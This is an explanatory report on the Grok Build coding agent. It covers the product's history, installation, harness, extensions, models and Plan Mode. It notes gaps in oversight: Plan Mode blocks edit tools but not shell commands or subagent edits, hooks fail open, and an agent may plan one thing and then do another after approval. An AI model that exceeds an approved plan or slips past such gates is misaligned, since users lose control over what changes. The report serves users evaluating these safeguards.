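# Grok Build's agent design: Plan Mode, parallel subagents and worktrees

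## What is Grok Build, and which product does the name now mean?

Grok Build is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit files and run commands to carry out a programming task. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released it as an early beta on 14 May 2026. It runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and starts with the command `grok`. It can draft a plan for the user to approve before it edits anything, hand parts of a large task to helper agents that work at the same time, and give those agents separate copies of the project's files.

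"Grok Build" now refers to both a terminal tool and a desktop application. SpaceX merged with xAI in 2026, bought the code editor Cursor in August, and renamed it "Grok Build" on 30 November. This report covers the terminal tool.

### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test by itself, so a programmer who uses one through a chat page has to paste code in and copy the answer out. A coding agent removes this copying by connecting the model to a harness, a second piece of software with access to the files and the command line. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are actions the harness can perform. To use a tool, the model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to, for example, read a file or run a command. The harness performs the action, adds the result to the conversation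 and sends the conversation back to the model.

Suppose a developer types "the login test fails, fix it". The model's first reply may be a tool call to run that test. The harness runs it and returns the error message. The model then calls a tool to read the file where the error arose, calls another to edit it, and probably reruns the test to check the edit. The loop ends when the model replies in text with no tool call. Because the model doesn't have to plan the whole sequence in advance, the agent can recover from a bad first guess, but it can also drift far from what the user wanted.

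SpaceXAI's note *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) gives a fair list of a harness's parts. A loop assembles the text for the model, parses the replies and dispatches the tool calls. Tools read, edit and search code and run commands. The other parts are a screen where the user reviews plans and changes, and a system for loading extensions.

The model and the harness are separate enough that either can change without the other. According to *Grok Build* (2026) by the cloud company DigitalOcean, its package of the terminal tool runs on GPT-5.5, Claude, Llama and several Chinese models. TanStack's *Grok Build*, a guide for web developers putting the tool behind a chat page, relies on the same separation. The Grok Build adapter starts the `grok` program, which runs its own loop and executes its own tools, whereas an ordinary adapter sends text to a model over the network.

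xAI itself has changed the model more than once. The tool launched on a model with the confusing name grok-build-0.1, according to the blog Build Fast with AI. In July 2026 Grok 4.5 became the default, as Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reported, and the tutorial site Real Python now gives grok-4.7 as the model behind the tool. A test result for "Grok Build" therefore means little until one knows which model and which version of the harness produced it.

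### The context window

A model keeps nothing from one exchange to the next, so the harness has to resend everything the model should take into account. The context window is the maximum it can send each time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vercel, a cloud company that sells access to grok-build-0.1, gives the model's window as 256K tokens in its listing, *Grok Build 0.1*.

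At roughly ten tokens per line, the context window holds about 25,000 lines of code, and many commercial projects are far larger. The window also has to hold the harness's instructions, the conversation so far, and the output of every command the agent has run, which can go on for pages when a build fails. A long investigation can fill it with material the agent no longer needs.

### The git that the rest requires

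Most programmers use Git to track changes to their code. A repository is a project's files and their recorded history. The history consists of commits, each a saved snapshot of the project with a short message and a link to the previous snapshot. A branch is a named line of commits. Developers start a new branch to work on a feature without changing the main version, and merge it back when the feature is ready. A diff shows which lines were removed and added between two versions.

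The working directory is the folder that holds the actual files that editors open and programs run. An edit there does not enter the history until someone commits it, and git cannot restore work that nobody saved to it. A repository usually has one working directory, which shows one branch at a time. This is rarely a problem for a single developer, but it becomes one when several agents work on the same project at once.

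Grok Build can run git for the user. xAI's product page, *Grok Build*, as of June 2026, lists staging (choosing which changes go into the next commit), committing, pushing (sending commits to a shared copy of the repository) and managing branches.

### Three problems and the features that answer them

Plan Mode blocks edits until the user has approved a written plan. This lets the user correct the guesses the model makes when a short request leaves details open. In xAI's example, the request is to move a website's login system from sessions to signed tokens. The sample plan puts the new system behind a switch and keeps the old one working for seven days, but another team might want to drop the old system immediately or keep it for a month. If the agent started without a plan, the developer would find out which option it chose only after it had edited a number of files.

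A task can also be too large for one context window. In xAI's example, a developer asks why a shop's software has slowed down. The cause could lie in the checkout flow, the order services, the pricing engine, the shared libraries, the fulfilment jobs or the infrastructure, and one agent that read all of that code would fill its window before it had finished comparing the areas. The main session, called the parent agent, therefore delegates parts of the work to subagents, which are child sessions that run in parallel, each with its own context window. In the example, six subagents explore the six areas at once.

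Agents that share a working directory can interfere with one another. If one agent reads a file, a second edits it, and the first then writes back a version based on the old text, the second agent's edit is lost. Problems can arise even when the agents edit different files. If one agent runs the tests while another is halfway through a change, the tests may fail and the first agent may look for a fault in code that was fine. Git worktrees address this by giving an agent an additional working directory, attached to the same repository but with its own checked-out files.

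The last of these problems, conflicting edits, arises partly from using parallel subagents to solve the one before it. A single agent has no other agents to conflict with, and six subagents that only read code, like those in xAI's illustration, cannot overwrite anything. Worktrees are useful when several agents write at once, or when the developer wants to keep editing while an agent works.

### From the May beta to version 1.0

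At first only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, xAI's most expensive plan, could use the tool, as ProPakistani (2026) reported the day after the launch. Build Fast with AI gives the plan's price as $299 a month and says access opened to all SuperGrok and X Premium+ subscribers on 25 May. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* still begins its second paragraph with "Today we're launching", but it lists the wider group of subscribers. xAI evidently revised the text after the 14 May launch, so it no longer gives the original terms of access.

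xAI, which had merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX earlier in the year, officially became SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. On 8 July it released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the model was available "in Grok Build, in Cursor on all plans". At that date, Grok Build and Cursor were still separate products from separate companies.

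SpaceXAI published the source code of the terminal tool on 15 July, shortly after a researcher found that an earlier version was uploading entire repositories to cloud storage. Version 1.0.0 followed on 7 August, according to eWeek's *Grok Build 1.0 Adds Full Command Previews as AI Agent Workflows Scale* (2026). Its most visible change was that permission requests now show the complete script the agent intends to run.

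Releases remained frequent after version 1.0. As of late November, the newest entry in xAI's *Changelog* (2026) was version 1.0.92, dated 19 November. If the company skipped no numbers, that is 92 further releases in 104 days. Most of the recent entries make small changes, such as to the width of a panel or the wording of a notice, but some change how subagents or the sandbox behave, so any description of what Grok Build does needs a date.

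### How Cursor became Grok Build

Cursor is a code editor with a language model built in. At first it completed the next few lines as a programmer typed, and it later added its own agents. Its maker, Anysphere, was an independent company, and the editor appealed to customers partly because they could choose among models from rival laboratories. In April 2026 Anysphere announced a partnership with Musk's company to train models, which Cursor describes as the start of the acquisition. (Cursor's statement calls the April partner SpaceXAI, although that name became official only some months later.) Ehsan (2026) reports in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in shares at an implied value of $60 billion. Anysphere still exists as a subsidiary.

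In August, Kay reported in *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as SpaceX Acquisition Nears* that Cursor had told staff at an all-hands meeting that the brand would probably disappear from new products in the coming months. In the end, the existing product lost it too.

On 4 October, Musk posted that the parent unit would change its name again, from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) explained that the new letters stand for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump wanted in place of "artificial intelligence". Musk gave no date for the change, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026), but SpaceXSI was in use by the end of November. Some pages still use older names for the same organisation, such as DigitalOcean's, which dates from 6 November and credits the tool to xAI.

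The announcement of 30 November read, "Today, Cursor becomes Grok Build." The desktop application kept its code editor, agent sessions and choice of third-party models. According to Ehsan, SpaceXSI told users that "the core app experience is unchanged". Bonifacic (2026) notes in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the application also retains the agent harness that made Cursor popular. From 7 December, teams that call the agent from Slack or GitHub will have to type @Build instead of @Cursor.

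According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the terminal tool kept its interface but moved to Cursor's harness when the Grok name replaced Cursor's. It also gained models from Anthropic and Google, along with several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Descriptions of the terminal tool from before 30 November, including the July source code, refer to the earlier harness, so their details may not apply to the current tool and need to be checked individually.

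You can usually tell from a text's date which product "Grok Build" refers to. Before 30 November 2026 the name meant the terminal tool, except where a price list or a programming interface used it for the model grok-build-0.1. Since then it has more often meant the desktop application. On the software directory AlternativeTo, the old Cursor entry is now titled "Grok Build" and describes a code editor.

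## How is Grok Build installed, and how does it turn a request into edits?

Installing the terminal tool takes one command. On macOS and Linux, the user types this line:

```
curl -fsSL https://x.ai/cli/install.sh | bash
```

Windows comes with a command line called PowerShell, where the equivalent is:

```
irm https://x.ai/cli/install.ps1 | iex
```

In both lines, the first half downloads a script, which is a text file of commands, and the vertical bar, or pipe, passes it directly to a program that runs it. The user doesn't see the script before it runs, and it can do anything the user's account can do, so the user has to trust whoever controls the server. Many developer tools install this way. A cautious user can save the script to a file and read it before running it.

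According to xAI's documentation as of 29 November, the script downloads the latest stable release and adds `grok` to the PATH, the list of folders where the shell looks for commands. Users get later versions by running `grok update`. Releasebot's *Grok Build Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the official changelog, lists a 2 November release that made the Windows installer check that the new program runs before replacing the old one. The installer does this because a company's network filter may return a "blocked" page in place of the download.

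Windows support was limited at first. In a Hacker News thread opened on launch day, an xAI engineer suggested running the Linux program inside WSL, Microsoft's Linux layer for Windows, because xAI had tested its Windows build less. By late June, the documentation included the PowerShell command. The November version supports PowerShell, WSL and Git Bash on Windows, Macs with Apple or Intel chips, and Linux on the two common processor types.

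### Signing in and paying

The first launch opens a browser for the user to sign in. On a remote machine with no browser, `grok login --device-auth` uses a code instead. Scripts read an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge, from the variable `XAI_API_KEY`. In SpaceXSI's *Quickstart* (2026), users add credits to their account before they create a key. Usage through a key is billed per token. When Grok 4.5 came out in July, Engadget reported a price of $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $6 per million tokens it produced.

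Most individual users sign in with a subscription. Commenters in the Hacker News thread reported that SuperGrok Heavy, the only plan with access at launch, was discounted to $99 a month for the first six months. One commenter who already paid $40 a month for a lesser plan could not get past the login. xAI extended access to SuperGrok and X Premium+ later in May. In July, Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, listed those two plans at $30 and $40 a month, so the cheapest plan with access was about a tenth of SuperGrok Heavy's original list price.

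The current terms are less clear. The documentation of 29 November requires a SpaceXSI account or an API key but doesn't specify a plan. EconoTimes' *Grok Build Adds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Models to Terminal Coding Agent* (2026) lists Premium, Teams and Enterprise as the plans that include OpenAI's models, but doesn't give their prices or explain how they relate to SuperGrok.

### One request, step by step

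xAI's launch announcement shows a small request from start to finish. The developer types "tighten install docs for headless mode". The tool edits one file, `docs/install.md`, offers the diff for review, and finishes in 21 seconds. The steps in between, as they worked in the harness that SpaceXAI published in July, are roughly these.

The harness first assembles the context from the system prompt (xAI's standing instructions to the model), the project's rules, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the new request. The developer can type `@` and a file's path to point to that file, so the model doesn't have to search for it.

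The model's first reply is probably a tool call to find or read the install page, which isn't in its context yet. The harness parses the reply to separate any text for the user from the tool call. It then checks whether the call is allowed, which can mean asking the user, before running it.

The result goes into the context for the next exchange, so token use builds up. The counter under xAI's example shows 16.8k, presumably tokens, for a change to one page of documentation. This step can also waste a lot of context without anyone noticing. According to Releasebot, a fix on 27 October stopped the harness from sending the results of many external tools to the model twice, which about halved the context used by each of those calls.

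Once the model has read the page, it calls an edit tool. The edit is usually a search and replace, in which the model supplies the old passage and the new one, and the harness swaps them in the file. The screen shows the change as a diff. If the user rejects it, the harness should undo only the agent's edit. Until a release on 4 November, rejecting a change could also overwrite edits that the user had saved to the same file in the meantime.

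The model may then check its work or change a second file before it ends the turn with a plain text reply. If the conversation outgrows the context window in a long session, the harness compacts it by replacing older material with something shorter, such as a summary. The model no longer has access to details the summary leaves out, but it can still reread the files on disk.

A user can correct the agent before its turn ends. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src d6a22a1aed70* (2026), a record of the source code released on 15 August, lists a setting that delivers new messages immediately instead of holding them until the agent finishes.

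### Project instructions and extensions

Developers can write down project instructions, such as how to run the tests and which libraries to avoid, in AGENTS.md, a plain text file that Grok Build loads at the start of every session. xAI's *AGENTS.md* (July 2026) sets out the search order. The tool first reads the user's personal rules in `~/.grok/`. If the project is a git repository, it then reads the rules in every folder from the top of the repository down to the one where the user started it. When two files conflict, the one in the deeper folder takes precedence. In xAI's example, a repository has general rules at the top, a frontend folder whose file requires React, and a backend folder whose file requires Express.

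The tool also reads rules that teams wrote for its competitors, including CLAUDE.md and the rule folders of Claude Code and Cursor. This makes it easy to try Grok Build on an existing project, but old, forgotten rules files will also affect its behaviour. Rules files have no size limit, and a 5,000-token file adds 5,000 tokens to every request in the session. xAI warns that the model follows short, specific instructions more reliably than long ones.

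AGENTS.md applies all the time. Four kinds of extension do more specific jobs:

- A skill is a set of instructions for one type of task, such as preparing a release. The model uses it when a task matches, or the user calls it by name.
- A plugin is a package that can contain skills, agents, hooks and MCP servers. Users install plugins from a marketplace or from any git repository.
- A hook is a command or web address that the harness calls at a fixed point in the loop, for example before each tool call.
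- An MCP server is a program that offers the agent extra tools, such as access to an issue tracker or a database, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

A skill is text that the model may misread or ignore, whereas a hook is ordinary code that runs every time. If a team wants the agent to format files after editing them, a line in AGENTS.md will usually work, but a hook will format them even when the model fails to follow the instruction.

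xAI's *Hooks* (2026) gives the locations: personal hooks are JSON files in `~/.grok/hooks/`, and a project keeps its own in `.grok/hooks/`. A project's hooks run only after the user has marked the folder as trusted, since otherwise anyone who downloaded a stranger's repository would also be running the stranger's commands. In the July version a hook could stop a tool call by returning "deny". If the hook crashed, returned garbage or exceeded its time limit (five seconds by default), the call went ahead anyway. A hook that is meant to block dangerous commands therefore fails in the unsafe direction.

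From the 15 August release, hooks could rewrite a tool call before it ran. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.14* (2026) reports that from 31 August they could also change the tool output the model sees. A team could use this to strip passwords from a log before the model reads it.

An MCP server can run locally on the developer's machine or remotely, over the web. xAI's *MCP Servers* gives the command `grok mcp add` for both, and users can instead list servers in the configuration file `~/.grok/config.toml`. The servers' tools appear beside the built-in ones, and each tool's name begins with its server's name, so two servers can both have a tool named "search".

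The command `grok inspect` lists the rules files, skills, plugins, hooks and MCP servers that Grok Build found for the current folder, with an approximate token count for each rules file.

### Three ways to run it

Typing `grok` in a project folder opens a full-screen terminal interface that accepts mouse and keyboard input. The user types requests, watches tool calls and reviews diffs there. A dashboard lists all open sessions and marks those waiting for an answer.

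In headless mode, which has no screen, the command `grok -p "List TODO comments"` sends one request, prints the answer and exits. This suits scripts and the automatic checks that many teams run on each new commit. xAI's *Headless & Scripting* lists three output formats: plain text, a single JSON object at the end, or a stream of JSON events as they happen. JSON is a structured text format that other programs can read easily. Nobody is present to answer permission requests, so the `--always-approve` flag can approve every tool call in advance. Tech Dev Notes' *Headless & Scripting* (2026), a copy of the same page from 28 June, adds that the tool saves these sessions in `~/.grok/sessions`. A second script can continue a session where the first one stopped.

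The third way to use Grok Build is inside a code editor, through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a shared format for messages between editors and agents. Any editor that supports ACP can work with any agent that does, so nobody has to write a separate connection for each pair. The editor starts Grok Build in the background with `grok agent stdio`, opens a session, sends the user's request, and displays the reply in pieces as they arrive. In the instructions from Zed, a code editor, the user picks Grok Build from a registry of ACP agents.

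In all three cases the harness still runs the loop, and the editor or script replaces only the screen. The xAI engineer wrote on Hacker News that there was "no point in standing guard to how you would want to use it".

### What the published source contains

The programmer Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines of Rust in the code on the day SpaceXAI released it, excluding blank lines and comments. Only about 3 per cent was copied unchanged from other projects. For comparison, he counted 950,933 lines in OpenAI's Codex. He concluded, "Terminal coding agents are significantly more complex than I had realized".

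The loop alone would need only a small fraction of that. xAI's README, the introductory file in the repository, shows how the company divided up the rest. One component draws the screen and handles input. Another runs the agent and contains the starting points for headless and editor use. A third holds the tools, and a fourth handles files, git, running commands and the checkpoints that let a user return to an earlier state. One of the remaining components handles formatted text and can draw flowcharts out of text characters.

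Willison found one system prompt for the main agent and another for subagents. The subagent prompt forbids the model from revealing the prompt's contents to the user. The main prompt has no such line, which he found odd.

Besides its own tools, Grok Build includes versions of tools from two other coding agents, Codex and the open-source OpenCode. The Codex tools are `apply_patch`, which makes edits, and three for searching and listing files. The eight OpenCode tools include `bash`, `edit`, `grep` and `todowrite`. According to a notice in the code, xAI ported them from those projects, and Willison judged that this complied with their licences. He guessed, but was not confident, that Grok Build switches between the sets, perhaps when it finds settings from another agent on the machine. Another possible reason for including several sets is that a model tends to handle tools it was trained on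 better than unfamiliar ones, so a harness that accepts many models may benefit from having them.

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change the code. A developer can compile it, connect it to a model on their own computer, and run the agent without SpaceXAI's servers. The company does not accept outside contributions. It develops the tool in an internal repository and copies the result to the public one from time to time. The first release was a single commit, so it doesn't include the history that would show how the design developed.

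### The models, and the confusion over the context window

xAI's launch announcement names no model, and early reports filled the gap differently. Chatly's *xAI Launches Grok Build in Early Beta to Take On Claude Code* paired Grok 4.3, xAI's general model, with a context window of 256,000 tokens. Other launch reports put the window at 2 million.

xAI's own documentation settles the question of the model. Tech Dev Notes' *pages/build/overview.md* (2026), a copy from 28 June, describes grok-build-0.1 as "the same model that powers Grok Build". The labels in the launch announcement's examples, which read "grok-build", fit with this.

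The 256,000-token window also belongs to grok-build-0.1. Vercel lists that figure, and Tech Jack Solutions attributes it to xAI. Grok 4.3 has a 1-million-token window, according to MCP Playground Online's *Test MCP With Grok (xAI)* (2026), which cites xAI's page for that model. Chatly apparently attached the right number to the wrong model, and the 2 million figure matches neither model. The evidence for the window is a little weaker than for the model, because xAI's number is reported second-hand.

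The sequence after that is clear, though not every date is:

| Model behind Grok Build | Evidence |
|---|---|
| grok-build-0.1 | xAI's documentation, 28 June |
| Grok 4.5 | Default from 8 July |
| Grok 4.6 | An undated later version of the documentation |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXSI's *Quickstart*, 13 November; still the flagship on 2 December |

Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (July 2025)* (2026), whose title evidently gives the wrong year, recorded the first switch, on 8 July, when xAI replaced both grok-4.3 and grok-build-0.1 with grok-4.5 throughout its documentation. The context window is no longer fixed either, and by November users could choose a larger one with the command `/context-window`.

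These were the defaults, but users had other options early on. Hisokawa (2026) reported in *Composer 2.5 Launches in Grok Build, Targets Coding Market* that Cursor's coding model was available in the terminal tool from 1 June, well before SpaceX bought Cursor. Users could also add any outside model by putting its web address and their own API key in the configuration file.

### The change of harness

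The screen looks the same, but the move to Cursor's harness on 30 November may affect most of the steps described above. The harness controls what goes into the context, how the tools work, and when a long session is compacted, so the same request to the same model can lead to different edits after the move.

The choice of models has changed more visibly. Users who wanted Claude in the terminal tool used to need a configuration entry and a separate Anthropic account, but they can now select it with `/model`. On 2 December SpaceXSI added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to EconoTimes, the update included no prices or performance tests for either model.

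OpenAI's models may not remain available in Grok Build. In August, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November. Faisal (2026), in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*, wrote on 1 December that OpenAI had done so, but two new OpenAI models were added a day later, so access had not ended. AlternativeTo more accurately reports that OpenAI extended the deadline and has not announced a new one. A team that builds its scripts around GPT-6.2 in Grok Build should have a second model ready.

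It is unclear how much of the published code is still in use. The code that draws the screen probably is, since the interface stayed. The code that runs the agent is the most likely to have been replaced, because Cursor's harness now does that job. The tools may or may not remain. The same is true of the code that finds AGENTS.md files and runs hooks, although Cursor has its own rules and hooks, which Grok Build could already read. EconoTimes still listed hooks, subagents and approval steps among the tool's features on 3 December, which suggests that they survived in some form, though they may not follow the same rules as before.

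The public repository doesn't resolve this. A copy of SpaceXAI's GitHub page shows that the repository was last updated on 10 September, more than eleven weeks before the change, and SpaceXAI does not appear to have published a list of the parts it kept. The documentation of 29 November also predates the change, by one day. Users can check some of this by running `grok inspect`, if the new version still has it, to list the rules and hooks that the tool finds. A listed hook may still behave differently than before, so anyone who relies on one to block a command should try that command again in a scratch repository.

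## What does Plan Mode block, and what does the user approve?

In Plan Mode, the agent can read the project and write a plan, but the harness rejects edits to any file except the plan. The mode ends when the user approves the plan or quits. xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026), last updated on 21 July, is the most detailed official description. xAI's shorter *Modes and Commands*, from 9 November, is consistent with it. Both predate the move to Cursor's harness, so the current version may differ in places.

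### From a request to an approved plan

The user can enter Plan Mode by typing `/plan`, which takes effect with the next prompt. Adding a task description after `/plan` starts the work at once. Pressing Shift+Tab once in a normal session also switches to Plan Mode, but further presses switch to the modes that approve tool calls automatically, so it's worth checking the status line before typing. The command for rereading a plan is now `/view-plan`, which xAI added in June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.17* (2026). Older guides may give `/plan` instead.

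The agent can also enter Plan Mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous. A user who didn't want a plan can leave with Shift+Tab once the agent is idle.

The agent then explores the project by searching the code, reading files and possibly running commands. If it has questions that the code doesn't answer, it can show the user a multiple-choice card. xAI's product page *Bring Grok to your computer* shows an agent with three questions, the first about the style of a design. The user can choose a minimal, bold or developer-focused look, or type a different answer. The agent incorporates the answers into the plan.

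It writes the plan to a file called `plan.md`, the only file its edit tools can change at this stage. When the draft is ready, the terminal opens a preview for review. The preview appears even if the user has switched on automatic approval for everything else, and even if the plan is empty. These keys work there:

| Key | Effect |
|---|---|
| `a` | Approves the plan, with any pending comments, and starts the work |
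| `s` | Requests changes: the user types notes and presses Enter |
| `c` | Adds a comment to the selected line or lines |
| `q` | Quits the plan and turns Plan Mode off |
| `Tab` | Moves between the preview and the prompt |

If the user has commented on the plan, `a` makes the agent start building straight away, so the user apparently doesn't get to see how it understood the comments. With `s`, Plan Mode stays on while the agent revises the plan. `a` is probably fine for a comment about a file name, but `s` is better for one that changes the order of the steps, because the user can check the revised plan.

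Pressing `q` removes the edit gate along with the plan. A user who dislikes a plan but doesn't want the agent to edit the code can instead press `s` and ask for a different plan.

xAI has kept adjusting the review screen. Since version 1.0.85, a plan waiting for approval triggers the same terminal notification as a permission request, which helps users who have gone off to do something else.

### Moving a login system from sessions to tokens

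xAI's standard example is a change to how a website recognises users who have logged in. With sessions, the server keeps a record of each login and gives the browser a cookie containing the record's ID. The browser sends the cookie with every request, and the server looks up the record.

A JSON Web Token (JWT) contains the user's identity and an expiry time, and the server signs it with a secret key. On later requests the server only has to check the signature, so it doesn't need a record of the login. But a server can't easily cancel a token it has no record of. Sites therefore often let these tokens expire within minutes and give the browser a second, longer-lived refresh token to exchange for new ones. With rotation, each refresh token works only once, and the server issues a new one at every exchange.

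The product page xAI's *Bring Grok into your terminal* shows a short plan for this change, and xAI's *Plan and implement code changes* walks through a similar conversation. In the walkthrough, the user wants old logins to keep working during the changeover. The agent explores the login code, finds everything that depends on sessions and proposes a migration in phases. The plan below rewords the one on the product page and adds a fourth step, PKCE, which comes up in the walkthrough:

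```
Summary: replace sessions with JWTs, behind a switch.
         Old logins keep working for 7 days.
1. Write jwtVerify, a function that checks tokens (src/lib/jwt.ts)
2. Add /auth/refresh, which rotates refresh tokens
3. Replace the session check in authMiddleware
4. Add PKCE to the login flow
```

`authMiddleware` runs before each page loads and checks whether the visitor is logged in. PKCE is an extra check in the login exchange, designed for apps that can't store a secret securely, such as phone apps.

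The user in the walkthrough asks for two changes. The middleware should come first, so that both login systems can run side by side, and the agent should skip PKCE, because all the site's clients are "confidential", meaning they can keep a secret. In the plan preview, the user could select step 3, press `c` and write:

```
Do this first, and accept both kinds of login.
```

The comment also clears up a possible contradiction. Step 3 is to "replace" the session check, but according to the summary, old logins will keep working for another week. The agent may have meant to keep the old check elsewhere, or it may have been about to log everyone out.

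xAI doesn't show the revised plan. It might look like this:

```
Summary: as before.
1. Write jwtVerify (src/lib/jwt.ts)
2. Make authMiddleware accept a JWT or an old session
3. Add /auth/refresh, which rotates refresh tokens
```

The revised plan puts the middleware second because it has to call `jwtVerify`, which doesn't exist yet. The agent couldn't follow "do this first" exactly, and the user can see in the plan what it did instead.

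The user approves and asks the agent to run the tests after each step. In xAI's account, one subagent now writes the middleware, another works on the refresh tokens and a third runs the tests. The edits appear as diffs, with a minus sign for removed lines and a plus sign for added ones. This is an invented diff for step 2:

```
 function authMiddleware(req, res, next) {
-  const user = sessions.get(req.cookies.sid)
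+  const user = (flags.jwt && jwtVerify(req.cookies.token))
+    || sessions.get(req.cookies.sid)
```

If the switch is on, the new code tries the token first and otherwise falls back on the old session. That matches the plan, but it may still be wrong. Many libraries for checking tokens raise an error when there is no token. If `jwtVerify` does the same, the program stops before it reaches the fallback, and a visitor with only an old session gets an error page. A test or a careful reading of the diff could catch this, but reviewing the plan couldn't, because the plan doesn't say what `jwtVerify` does with a missing token.

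### What the gate covers

The harness enforces the edit gate, so the gate doesn't depend on the model following instructions. If the model calls an edit tool on any file other than `plan.md`, the call fails and the model gets a short error message. By contrast, when the programmer Ronacher (2025) examined Claude Code's plan mode in December 2025, he found that the edit tool remained available and that the mode worked mainly through instructions in the prompt.

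Plan Mode hasn't always been this strict. A June copy of xAI's documentation, kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), already described it as blocking write tools. But Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.98* (2026), which covers the 12 July release, lists the outright rejection of edits as a change, "including under always-approve", so some edits could presumably get through before then.

Other tool calls depend on the permission mode, the setting that decides when the agent must ask for consent. As xAI's *Permissions* explains, the default mode, ask, prompts the user for anything not already allowed. In auto mode a classifier approves calls that look safe, and always-approve lets calls through unless a rule or hook forbids them. Here is how xAI's July documentation describes each kind of action during planning:

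| Action during planning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Edit tool, on `plan.md` | The agent can use it |
| Edit tool, on any other file | The harness rejects it in every permission mode |
| Reading files | Follows the permission mode |
| Shell commands | Follow the permission mode, and can write to files |
| MCP tools | Follow the permission mode |
| Edits by a subagent | Outside the parent's gate; follow the permission mode the subagent inherits |

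The product page is less precise. In June it read "every edit is blocked until you approve", and the line was still there in August, after xAI had documented the exceptions. It is true if "edit" means a call to one of the parent agent's edit tools, but most readers would take it to mean that no file in the project can change before approval, which is false.

xAI doesn't explain why it left the shell out, but there is a practical reason. An edit tool receives a file path, so the harness can easily check whether the path is that of the plan file. A shell command starts another program, and the harness often can't tell from the command what that program will write. Even running the tests may leave reports and temporary files behind. A complete ban on shell commands would keep the agent from running tests or looking through the git history, and its plans would probably be worse for it.

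MCP tools also vary in whether they change anything, since one may only look up a ticket while another closes it. In version 1.0.1, released on 11 August, xAI had tools report whether they only read data, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src be713136d2a6* (2026). Plan Mode could use these reports to reject tools that write, but xAI didn't mention this when it described the mode in November.

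The protection Plan Mode gives therefore depends on the underlying permission mode. In ask mode, Grok Build prompts the user before running a shell command they haven't already allowed. In always-approve mode, the command runs unless a rule or hook forbids it. Users can easily forget which permission mode is active during planning, because the status line shows only `plan` and the auto or always-approve label doesn't return until Plan Mode ends.

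In May 2026, Tech Jack Solutions' *Grok Build CLI Beta* criticised xAI for not disclosing whether the approval gate covered every type of operation or only file writes. It warned that a tool that requires approval for file writes but not for shell commands gives teams "a false sense of control". xAI later answered the question by adding pages on Plan Mode and permissions to its documentation. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) dates these pages to 22 July.

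Plan Mode's gate covers edit tools but not the shell, which largely confirms the critics' fears. This is less alarming in the default mode, where shell commands have their own check. A company that lets its developers use always-approve has more reason to worry and would need other limits, such as a sandbox or rules that deny particular commands.

### Approving a plan and approving an action

To approve an action, the user reviews one tool call, such as a command or a file change, and decides whether it may run. Approving a plan means agreeing to a description of many actions that the model hasn't worked out yet.

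A wrong approach is easier to catch in the plan than in a series of permission prompts. The login plan fits on one screen and shows which files it touches, in what order, and that it keeps old logins for seven days. The order of the changes would be hard to work out from forty separate prompts.

The plan doesn't contain the code, though, and it probably doesn't list every command the agent will run or package it will install. The agent may also discover halfway through that a forgotten part of the site reads the session records directly. It then has to improvise a change that the user never approved.

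Tech Jack Solutions' *Agentic Coding's Plan-Mode Convergence* adds that a plan is harder to judge than a diff because the reader has to predict what the approach will produce, but that people tend to approve diffs too readily because the work already looks finished. Its more serious objection is that an agent may plan one thing and do another. When the article appeared in May, none of the makers of the four tools it compared, including Grok Build, had published data on how often that happens.

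xAI describes no mechanism in Plan Mode that forces the agent to follow the plan after approval. Approval lifts the block on edits to every file, including files the plan doesn't mention, and the permission mode again determines which edits need consent. The plan does influence the model, which can reread `plan.md` if the conversation has grown long, but the harness doesn't appear to compare each edit with the approved steps.

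The existing checks are optional or come late. The user can read the diffs, and the agent can start a reviewer subagent to compare the finished changes with the original plan and flag any differences, as in the last step of xAI's walkthrough. This review is useful, but it happens after the files have been edited, and the reviewer is also a language model that may miss things.

The `/goal` command checks the result instead of the steps. The user describes an end state, such as a passing test suite, and the agent keeps working until most of a panel of reviewer subagents agree that it has reached that state. For the login example, the goal could be that the login tests pass with both an old session and a new token. That would catch the broken fallback if a test covered it.

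The `/rewind` command stopped restoring files in version 1.0.1 and now only shortens the conversation. Users should commit their work to git before approving a large plan, so they can undo any changes that depart from it.

All of this assumes the user reads the plan. Nadeem (2026), in *Plan mode is dead*, doubts that many will. Nadeem built Nuanced, a desktop coding app, around the idea that a user and an agent should agree on a detailed specification before coding began. Early users showed little interest in the specifications, which were long and machine-written, and Nadeem's own eyes "kept glazing over". The team added a guided tour of each document, but this only put more text on the screen.

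Nadeem also objects that requiring a finished plan first makes programmers stop thinking too early, because they often learn what they want by trying something and looking at the result. Nadeem thinks better models further weaken the case for planning, because they can reliably make more of the small decisions themselves.

This is one developer's experience with one failed product, and Nuanced required much more reading than xAI's sample plan, which opens with a one-line summary. The point about length still applies to Grok Build. A user who presses `a` on a 300-line plan without reading it has approved it only formally, and asking for a one-page version with `s` would be worth the time. The point about sequence is harder to answer, because a user who learns something new during the build can go back into Plan Mode but has to think of doing so.

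### When to skip it, and what happens in scripts

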